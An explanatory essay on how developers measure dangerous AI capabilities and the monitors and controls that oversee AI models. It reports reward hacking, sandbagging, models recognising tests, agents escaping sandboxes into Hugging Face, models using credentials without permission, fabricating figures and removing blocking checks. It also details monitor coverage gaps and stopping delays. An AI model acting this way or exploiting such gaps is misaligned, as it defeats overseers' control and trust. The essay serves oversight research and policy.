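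Newer models have also been released, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Weaker evidence comes from an exercise in Anthropic's account of its Mythos 5.2 model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of 16 participants who worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise suggests that the newer model saves more time, but it relied on opinions and estimates about written work, whereas Hong and colleagues counted living cells.

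### Ten runs on a practice network

Cyber tests can avoid the gap between written answers and practical work. A cyber range is a mock computer network, separate from real systems, on which people or models can practise an attack. The UK AI Security Institute built one that takes 32 steps to complete. It reported that a model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs, and later reported 6 of 10.

A long sequence of steps is a severe test of reliability. If every step were equally hard and one mistake ended the run, a model would need to get each step right about 96% of the time to finish 30% of runs, and about 98% of the time to finish 60%. A small improvement in reliability at each step can therefore double the final score.

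It is less clear that the score really doubled. Ten runs are few, and a model with the same underlying ability could do better in one batch than in another. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of cases. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

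(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a success rate of 50%. The first two rows below are the Institute's results, and the rest show what longer tests with the same success rates would have established.

| Successes | 95% interval | Above or below 50%? |
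|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Undecided |
| 6 of 10 | 31–83% | Undecided |
| 9 of 30 | 17–48% | Below |
| 18 of 30 | 42–75% | Undecided |
| 60 of 100 | 50.2–69% | Above, barely |

Neither of the Institute's results can show whether the true success rate is above or below 50%, because with ten runs, only 0, 1, 9 or 10 successes would produce an interval that excludes 50%. The two results don't firmly establish an improvement either. Randomly shuffling the nine successes among the twenty runs would produce a gap of three or more between the two sets of ten about 37% of the time.

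The decision then depends on how the policy treats unclear results, as it did with Google's "cannot rule out" wording. Both results permit release if the policy blocks it only when testing shows a rate above 50%, and both block release if the developer has to show a rate below 50%.

Kestrel, the invented model from earlier, completed 34 of 100 break-ins against a ceiling of 25%. The 95% confidence interval is 25.5% to 43.7%, so its true success rate may be only slightly above the ceiling. The weaker version completed 18, with an interval of 12% to 27%. Because that interval extends past the ceiling, a strict regulator would want more runs before agreeing that the weaker version was under it.

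A 50% threshold may also be the wrong one for this danger, because one genuine success is enough to show that a model *can* complete the attack. On Meta's pass@10 measure, which counts at least one success in ten tries, a 30% success rate per try becomes 97%. The intervals also cover only random variation between runs. They don't account for differences between the practice network and a real company's, which may matter far more and which extra runs would not reduce.

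### Weak elicitation and the choice of harness

A low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's ability. Elicitation is the work of bringing out that ability with better instructions, tools, more attempts or further training. Suppose Kestrel completes 12 of 100 break-ins with simple instructions, 24 with better tools and 34 with more time. A developer that stopped after the first round could truthfully report a score well under the ceiling. The rise from round to round is a sign that the earlier elicitation was weak. If the score is still climbing when the testers stop, they have found only a lower limit on the model's ability.

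Developers sometimes admit that a test may not have drawn out a model's full ability. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "under-elicited" on a test of whether it could take rare harmful actions at strategically chosen moments. This undermined Anthropic's confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. Thezvi would assume that future models have this ability, since a model trying to deceive its developer would have a reason to fail. Other signs of weak elicitation can include refusals or broken tools in the transcripts, or a model doing poorly on the test but well on harmless tasks that need the same skill.

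The **harness**, the software that connects a model to a task, can affect test results as much as the instructions do. It determines what the model sees, how it keeps track of earlier steps and which tools it can use. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The puzzles don't test dangerous capabilities, but the same scores on a test that did would put the model below a 75% threshold with the first harness and above it with the second.

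Both scores are useful. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models because every developer's model is tested in the same way. The higher score is a better guide for a release decision if users could get a similar harness, and people who mean harm can be expected to look for one. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, instructions and tools. Developers should therefore report the harness with the score, and ideally a second score under a different harness, because readers cannot tell from one score how much the harness affected it.

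### Cheating

A score can also be too high. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes Anthropic's warning about "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to pass a test without doing what the test is supposed to measure. It may find the answers in the test environment, or satisfy a grader that rewards superficial compliance. A related problem is contamination, where the questions were in the model's training data and it can recognise them.

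METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. At forty hours a week, that ranges from about a day and a half of work to more than six and a half weeks.

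A model's measured success rate depends on how evaluators count runs in which it cheats. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds honestly in 50, fails in 30 and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 50% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 62.5% if they discard those runs and 70% if they count them as successes. Estimates of its time horizon can vary much more, because a few runs on the longest tasks may determine the task length at which the success rate falls to half.

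There are three ways to score runs in which the model cheated, and none is plainly correct. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have completed the task without the shortcut. Discarding them biases the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. Evaluators should publish all three figures and, if these fall on different sides of a threshold, fix the test and run it again.

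Evaluators find cheating by reading transcripts of what the model did, since the final score alone usually does not reveal it. Having another AI model read the transcripts is faster but adds errors. According to Kumari, Anthropic cautions that AI graders can overlook harmful content, favour long answers or prefer models from their own company. An AI grader may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though it also contains dangerous information.

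### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. In a capability test, the main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs poorly. Anthropic says that a person could instruct a model to sandbag, or that the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces.

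Models do not always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluation is testing for, and was surprised to find that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in use. This suggests that the tests ranked the models' safety fairly well but were a poor measure of how often a model would misbehave.

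Anthropic met a similar problem when it rebuilt one of its cyber incidents as a simulation and ran two newer models through it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, though still at rates Anthropic called concerning. Before taking these actions, they had always stated that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was right to be cautious about generalising from this. The models might behave better on a real network, but a model can be mistaken about whether it is on one, and in the original incidents, tests had led to break-ins at real organisations.

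The most obvious sign that a model has recognized a test is that it says so in its written reasoning. Evaluators can also compare runs in which it says this with runs in which it doesn't, or compare tests with real use. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Even if such a check had found no cases and the grader never missed one, the sandbagging rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). More worryingly, the check depends on the model leaving visible evidence. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever saying so, but thezvi doubts that this will remain true as models become more capable.

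### Easy tests and short conversations

When models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single requests that clearly involved a risk of self-harm, and its successor Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. The difference was much larger in conversations with several turns, where Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 56% of the time and Opus 4.5 86%.

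When several generations of models score near the top of a test for a dangerous capability, evaluators can no longer use the test to rule out danger or measure how fast the danger is growing. Tests can also be too hard. In the laboratory trial, so few people completed the core tasks that the final result could hardly show whether the models helped, and the benefit appeared mainly in the intermediate steps.

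The gap between single requests and conversations also supports a central complaint in Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Kumari relays an example in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question might look innocent to a grader who saw only that question.

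A model that responds appropriately 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting through 20 turns without a lapse, if each turn is independent. Real turns are not independent, since a user can build on what the model has already said. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tracks the rate of safe responses turn by turn, including after the first unsafe one, while a second AI model plays the adversary. It measures the adversary's pressure separately, because a falling safety rate could mean that the model is weakening or that the adversary is pushing harder.

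Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement, in which one AI model plays a user who reacts to the answers, and the whole conversation fails if any response is inappropriate. It also recommends counting refusals of harmless requests. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test of refusals but would give no help to people in a crisis.

### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

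If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it has the ability, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, held back, or been given poor instructions, too little time or a bad harness. A failure rules out the ability only as far as evaluators can rule out these other explanations.

Suppose that before a test, an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability. The table shows how likely she should think this is after the test, depending on how often the test reveals the ability when a model has it and how often it gives a false success.

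| Test detects a real ability | Test gives a false success | Chance of ability after a success | Chance of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 98% | 17% |
| 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

With weak elicitation (the second row), a success is still nearly conclusive, but a failure lowers her estimate only from 50% to 42%. A system card could accurately report that the model failed the test, and she would learn almost nothing from it. In the last row, the model often cheats, so a success is no stronger evidence than a failure. Successes are therefore stronger evidence than failures only if someone has checked them for cheating.

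A model's failures on these tests are still useful evidence, and without them no developer could justify a release on the grounds of low capability. When several serious attempts by different teams with good tools and generous time all fail to elicit an ability, they can show that the model is unlikely to be hiding it. The attempts need to differ, though, because ten runs with the same bad instructions will tend to fail for the same reason.

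### What a usable result states

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* describes the measurement of AI safety as still relatively immature, so readers cannot rely on a shared convention to infer what a report omits. A report on Kestrel's break-in test that could inform a release decision might contain the following invented details.

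| What to state | Kestrel's break-in test |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether Kestrel completes more than 25% of break-ins |
| Model tested | The version intended for release, with safeguards off |
| Distance from the harm | Small simulated networks with nobody defending them |
| Set-up | The developer's best harness, eight hours a run, one try per network |
| Elicitation | Three rounds: 12, 24 and 34 successes out of 100, still rising at the end |
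| Result | 34 of 100, with a 95% interval of 25.5% to 43.7% |
| Cheating | Six runs, counted as failures; the result would be 40 if they counted as successes |
| Recognition | Kestrel mentioned a test in 41 runs and succeeded in 15 of them, against 19 of the other 59 |
| Decision rule, fixed beforehand | No release unless the whole interval is below 25% |

With these details, a reader can see that Kestrel fails the rule however the evaluators treat cheating, and that it did about equally well whether or not it mentioned a test. The rising scores mean its real ability may be higher, but that doesn't change the decision here. If the developer had stopped at 12, the same entry on rising scores would have been the best reason to distrust the result.

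Developers can easily leave out the decision rule. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with new kinds of biological or chemical weapon. thezvi agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell how high a score would have changed that judgment. He worries that each model will be only modestly better than the last, so that no single comparison looks alarming. A score fixed in advance would at least show how far each new model had moved toward the threshold.

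## Measuring whether safeguards and monitoring work

Applying a safeguard condition requires measuring how well the safeguards work. Some safeguards, such as refusals and filters, block harm directly. A monitor, usually another AI model, instead reads what the model is doing and raises an alert, which a person or program then has to act on.

Developers typically use several safeguards as complementary layers, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. The invented model Kestrel helped with 6 of 1,000 disguised requests for help with an attack. If a monitor detects 90% of such cases, 0.6 in 1,000 would get past both if their failures were independent, but the figure could be close to 6 if the disguises that work on Kestrel also work on the monitor. To measure the combined rate, testers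 have to run both together and count the harmful answers that trigger no alert.

### What developers monitor

Developers monitor users' requests mainly to detect misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares the designs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published for this. In both, a probe that needs little compute screens the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model to examine more closely. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's "activations", the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Anthropic found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. Anthropic's design examines each request together with the answer, while Google DeepMind's examines only the request.

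Agents need a different kind of monitor because they can do damage that no user intended. The monitor reads the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, and usually the reasoning it writes before acting. Context can change what an action means. OpenAI described an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. Someone who saw only the action might think it was sabotage.

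Developers also monitor models that only their own staff use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after writing new tests and adding a monitor that follows whole sessions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives further reasons to monitor internal use: staff may work with versions that lack the usual guardrails, and a model that writes research code could quietly tamper with experiments.

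After release, developers look for failures that no test anticipated. OpenAI has used reasoning models to search real conversations for signs that a model failed the user, including cases the user did not notice. It also publishes "misalignment reports" on individual incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* covers six of them, including one in which a model used an exposed access key without permission, still could not find the figures it was looking for, and made them up. Outsiders can learn from such reports what kinds of failure occur, but not how often, because they do not know how many incidents OpenAI missed or left unpublished.

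### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a chain of checks numbered from 0 to 3. The early ones are cheap and the later ones use more computing power. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* summarises them:

- **Check 0.** Probes look for worrying patterns in the model's activations. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms as the price.
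- **Check 1.** A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- **Check 2.** An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
- **Check 3.** For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to check 1 for frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train the most capable models by trial, error and reward, and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewing model checks both at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

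A person who receives an alert needs a rule for unclear cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. If an alert suggested a breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is a sensible default because uncertainty leads to a pause. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model instead pauses the session first, and the user can then resume it if the alert was a mistake.

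An incident in September 2026 shows how much time can pass between an alert and a stop. An agent in training got through a gap in its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. There was confusion about whether to stop it, and nobody ended it by hand for two and a half hours. Detection took only about a tenth of the time between the breach and the stop.

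### Six quantities a developer could report

| Quantity | Definition | How a good figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of activity that the monitor examines | The unexamined part may include the riskiest work |
| Detection rate | Share of the harmful cases it examines that trigger an alert | A monitor that flags everything scores 100% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases that trigger an alert | A tiny share of a huge number is still a lot of alerts |
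| Time to human review | Time from the start of the behaviour until a person looks at it | An average can hide a few very long waits |
| Time to stop | Time from the start of the behaviour until the model can do no more | The developer may start the clock only at the decision to stop |
| Change in monitorability | Difference in detection rate between two models, with the same monitor, kinds of case and false-alarm rate | The developer may have improved the monitor in between, which hides a decline |

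Coverage limits how much harm a monitor can catch. If harm is spread evenly across activity, a monitor that examines 60% of activity and catches 90% of the harmful cases it examines will catch 54% of all harmful cases. But harm may well be spread unevenly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in that test, Diario TI reports, so their detection rate made no difference.

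Developers have a financial reason to leave gaps in monitoring. OpenAI's August monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company does not intend to bill customers for it. A developer that absorbs the cost saves money on every job it doesn't monitor, which is a good argument for publishing monitoring coverage as a percentage.

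### Nine true alerts among a thousand

The false-alarm rate matters most when harm is rare. In an invented example, people use Kestrel in a million sessions in a week, and ten of these are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are true. If each one takes ten minutes to review, the week's alerts take 168 hours, or a little over four people working full-time. In general,

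share of alerts that are true = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the same million sessions and changes only the monitor.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
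| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Perfect detection barely changes the reviewers' weekly workload, while a tenfold cut in false alarms removes most of it. A developer could truthfully report "90% detection" for both the first and third rows. The share of alerts that are true is no better as a single measure, because it is highest in the last row, where the monitor misses half of the harmful sessions.

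A monitor can be useful even if few of its alerts are true. Reviewing 112 alerts to find one harmful session is worth the effort if that session might have contributed to a biological weapon. A low share of true alerts becomes a problem when there are more alerts than staff can read, or when reviewers have dismissed so many false alerts that they also dismiss a true one. Automated checks between the first alert and a human reviewer can help. Suppose a second monitor passes on 95% of Kestrel's true alerts and only 2% of the false ones. Reviewers would then get about 29 alerts a week, eight or nine of them true. But the system as a whole would catch 85.5% of the harmful sessions instead of 90%, because each check misses some.

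### Why staged cases can mislead

In the example, somebody knew that exactly ten sessions were harmful. Nobody knows the number in real use, so developers measure detection on cases they have staged or recorded, which are often few. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 staged attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 70% to 97%, and this range applies only to attacks like the staged ones.

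OpenAI tested its current monitors by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the original incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours after that point. A replay is better evidence than an invented scenario because the behaviour really happened. However, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so one would expect the monitors to do well on it. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of the result.

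The people and models under observation also change. Anthropic says its probes need more testing against attackers who adapt to them. Google DeepMind's monitor struggled even with existing attacks, which succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method studied, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. For agents, OpenAI warns that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that blocking an action hides what the model would have done next.

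OpenAI has responded partly by generating more varied cases. It gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave, and the agents change the task after each attempt. In these audits, models have used other people's credentials and removed checks that blocked their progress. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would catch the same behaviour.

Another approach is to check a random sample of the activity that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI does this with its probes, sending 5% of the traffic they pass to the next check. The sample will reveal common failures quickly, but it is much weaker for rare ones. If the monitor missed *M* of Kestrel's harmful sessions, the chance that a 5% sample contains none of them is

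0.95^*M*

If the monitor missed one harmful session, there is a 95% chance that the sample will not include it. If reviewers check the whole sample without error and find no harmful sessions, the monitor could still have missed as many as 58, at 95% confidence. If it had caught 9 and missed 58, its real detection rate would be 13%, even though it caught 90% of the staged cases.

### OpenAI's November account and Control Room

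OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how monitoring fits with the company's three other protections, which are alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in an isolated environment) and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI relies on the four to different degrees in research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Isolation matters most at the research stage. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During internal use, staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then depends more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring.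 In external deployment, OpenAI must guard against misuse as well as misalignment, and on a much larger scale.

OpenAI is fairly specific about what it monitors. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. It says it also monitors all internal Codex traffic. For other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it says it covers "most" work, which could mean 55% or 95%.

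The stopping mechanism has its own description in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code obtains an identification number from Control Room, a central service.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software running the model.
3. That software asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
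4. If a monitor or a researcher has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for it.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions briefly to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room itself fails, the system refuses every request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that this protection covers all research jobs on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research.

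Putting the control where the model runs is a good choice, because researchers constantly rewrite the code for their own jobs and could easily break a stopping mechanism there. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may continue without the model, so a program the model had already started might keep running.

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. In the September incident, nearly all the delay came before an effective instruction. Suppose OpenAI checked an agent every 30 minutes and still followed its August targets of 30 minutes to issue an alert and 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The agent could misbehave for an hour and a half before the 35 seconds began, even if everyone met their targets. Automatic stops could make this delay much shorter, and a useful disclosure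 would state how often they happen and how often they fail.

CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job and how many of those stops were false alarms. A reader can use the six quantities to see what the published figures establish and what else would make them useful.

| Quantity | What OpenAI has reported | What a reader needs with it |
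|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Every" or "most" jobs, depending on the model | A percentage, and a description of the unmonitored work |
| Detection rate | Alerts in one replayed incident and one real one | The number and kinds of case tested, including misses |
| False-alarm rate | Probes that tolerate false alarms | False alerts per day at each check |
| Time to human review | Three minutes after the alert in September | The median and the slowest cases |
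| Time to stop | At most 35 seconds after the instruction | The time from the behaviour to the instruction |
| Change in monitorability | Monitoring gets harder as capability grows | The size of the change for each new model |

An outsider cannot verify any of this from the published text. But an assessor with access could disprove "every evaluation" by finding an unmonitored one, or "at most 35 seconds" by stopping a job and timing it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's monitoring, and both METR and any later assessor can test these specific claims.

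OpenAI requires every research job involving agents to have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. This requirement is harder to judge because approval could involve a demanding review or just a short form. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, calls safety cases an aspirational goal and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

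### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

The results of the misuse monitors that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published are difficult to compare. Anthropic's probes detect misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did well in red-teaming. Google DeepMind's probes detect misuse related to cyberattacks, which is harder to identify, probably because legitimate security work resembles an attack. Its higher failure rate therefore does not show that its monitor is worse. Neither company's paper covers a model that misbehaves without a user directing it to, which is the main subject of OpenAI's recent disclosures.

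Company policies give less detail about performance. A Future of Life Institute comparison from late 2025 found that Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models required red-teaming, monitoring and rapid fixes, but described these as general outcomes without measurable procedures. Google DeepMind's framework provided for a safety case before deployment, which the company could update if monitoring after release justified it. OpenAI's called for an internal report on the measured effectiveness of each safeguard, though its list of safeguards was only illustrative. The institute found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies.

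### When models become harder to monitor

A monitor that works on one model may work less well on the next. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable, and that it therefore wants the first of its proposed industry limits to focus on monitorability. As stated, the finding is too general for a regulator to judge how much harder GPT-6 Astra is to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

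Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 staged cases with an old model and 80 of 100 with a new one, at the same false-alarm rate. The detection rate has fallen by ten points, but the number of missed cases has doubled. If the developer then improves the monitor and gets back to 90, it should publish both results for the new model. The later result shows how well the current system works, and the earlier one shows how fast the developer has to improve its monitors to keep up.

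A fall in alerts is also ambiguous. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, alerts may fall because the model has learned to behave better or because it has learned to write reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI's October account discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors, will examine whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable.

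In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi doubts that monitoring can be the main protection for long. He praises OpenAI for taking its long-running model offline, but rejects relying on monitors to catch a model's constant escape attempts while it gets better at them. He thinks developers can safely learn from such failures if they fix the underlying cause, but expects trouble later if they only patch each one. OpenAI does not claim that monitoring is enough, since it also lists alignment among its protections. But thezvi's objection suggests publishing how often a model attempts something it shouldn't, whether or not anything stops it, alongside the detection rate. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts and a new model makes twice as many, twice as many will get through.

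## What developers publish and what the law requires of them

A developer that counts how often a model attempts something it shouldn't could publish the count in four kinds of document. Each is meant to answer a different question, and the count would mean something different in each.

In a **safety framework**, a company sets out what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. The company writes the framework before it has the test results, so the number here would be a limit. For example, the developer of the invented model Kestrel might promise to withdraw the model from staff use if it makes more than five such attempts in 1,000 sessions. Readers can't tell from the framework whether the company kept that promise.

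A **system card**, published with the model, reports what the company found in testing. A number in it would be a test result, say three attempts in 1,000 test sessions. The card starts to go out of date as soon as users find new ways around the safeguards. A company might not write one for a model it never releases.

A **periodic risk report** assesses how much risk a company is creating at a given date. It covers all of the company's models, including those that only staff use. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months. Such a report could show the metric as a trend over time.

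An **incident report** describes a single event in which something went wrong, including how the company found out and what it changed afterwards. By itself, it doesn't show how often such events happen.

The documents are more useful together. For example, if the framework sets a limit of five attempts, the card reports three, and a risk report three months later reports eight, readers know that the company should have withdrawn Kestrel and can ask whether it did.

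### Rewriting a vague claim

System cards often contain sentences like this invented one:

> Extensive red-teaming by outside experts found Kestrel's safeguards against biological misuse to be robust.

It is hard to imagine a test result that would prove this false. "Extensive" could mean ten hours or ten thousand, and "robust" has no stated level. An outsider could check the following version:

> Twelve outside biologists each spent 40 hours trying to make the release version of Kestrel, with every safeguard on, answer 50 questions about dangerous pathogens. They could use any method available to customers, and we paid a bonus for each success. Kestrel gave a usable answer in 9 of the 600 pairings of tester and question, or 1.5% (95% interval: 0.8% to 2.8%). Three testers got at least one usable answer. Before testing, we decided to release Kestrel only if the whole interval was below 3%.

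A regulator could now recount the successes from the transcripts, and another team could repeat the test to see whether it got a similar rate. Readers can also see that one more usable answer would have raised the top of the interval to 3.04%, and that the developer's own rule would then have blocked the release.

The new version shows that the developer counted failures by pairing rather than by tester, a choice that the word "robust" concealed. Kestrel failed in 1.5% of pairings, but 25% of the testers made it fail at least once. With only twelve testers, the 95% interval for that share runs from 9% to 53%. The share of testers is arguably the better measure of the threat, for the same reason that Meta counts any success in ten tries. The interval for the pairings is also too narrow, because it treats them as independent, while a tester who finds a trick on one question will try it on the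 next. A critic could reasonably say that the developer chose the wrong rule, a criticism that was not possible before because the original sentence did not state a rule.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. All of them must publish a basic report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can contain all of this. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains that these large developers must also update their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

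Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

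SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but it doesn't forbid the release of a model that fails a test. Suppose Kestrel's developer has published a ceiling of 25 break-ins in 100 and releases the model after it completes 34. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as for a missing document, an unreported incident or a misleading statement about risk. But if the developer had promised only to "consider" the result, the release would probably be lawful. As the law is written, the developer could also raise its ceiling just before the release and explain the change up to 30 days later.

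New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act requires developers to make disclosures and follow their own frameworks, but it sets no test that a model must pass.

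The European Union's AI Act covers more models because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter gives the details. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

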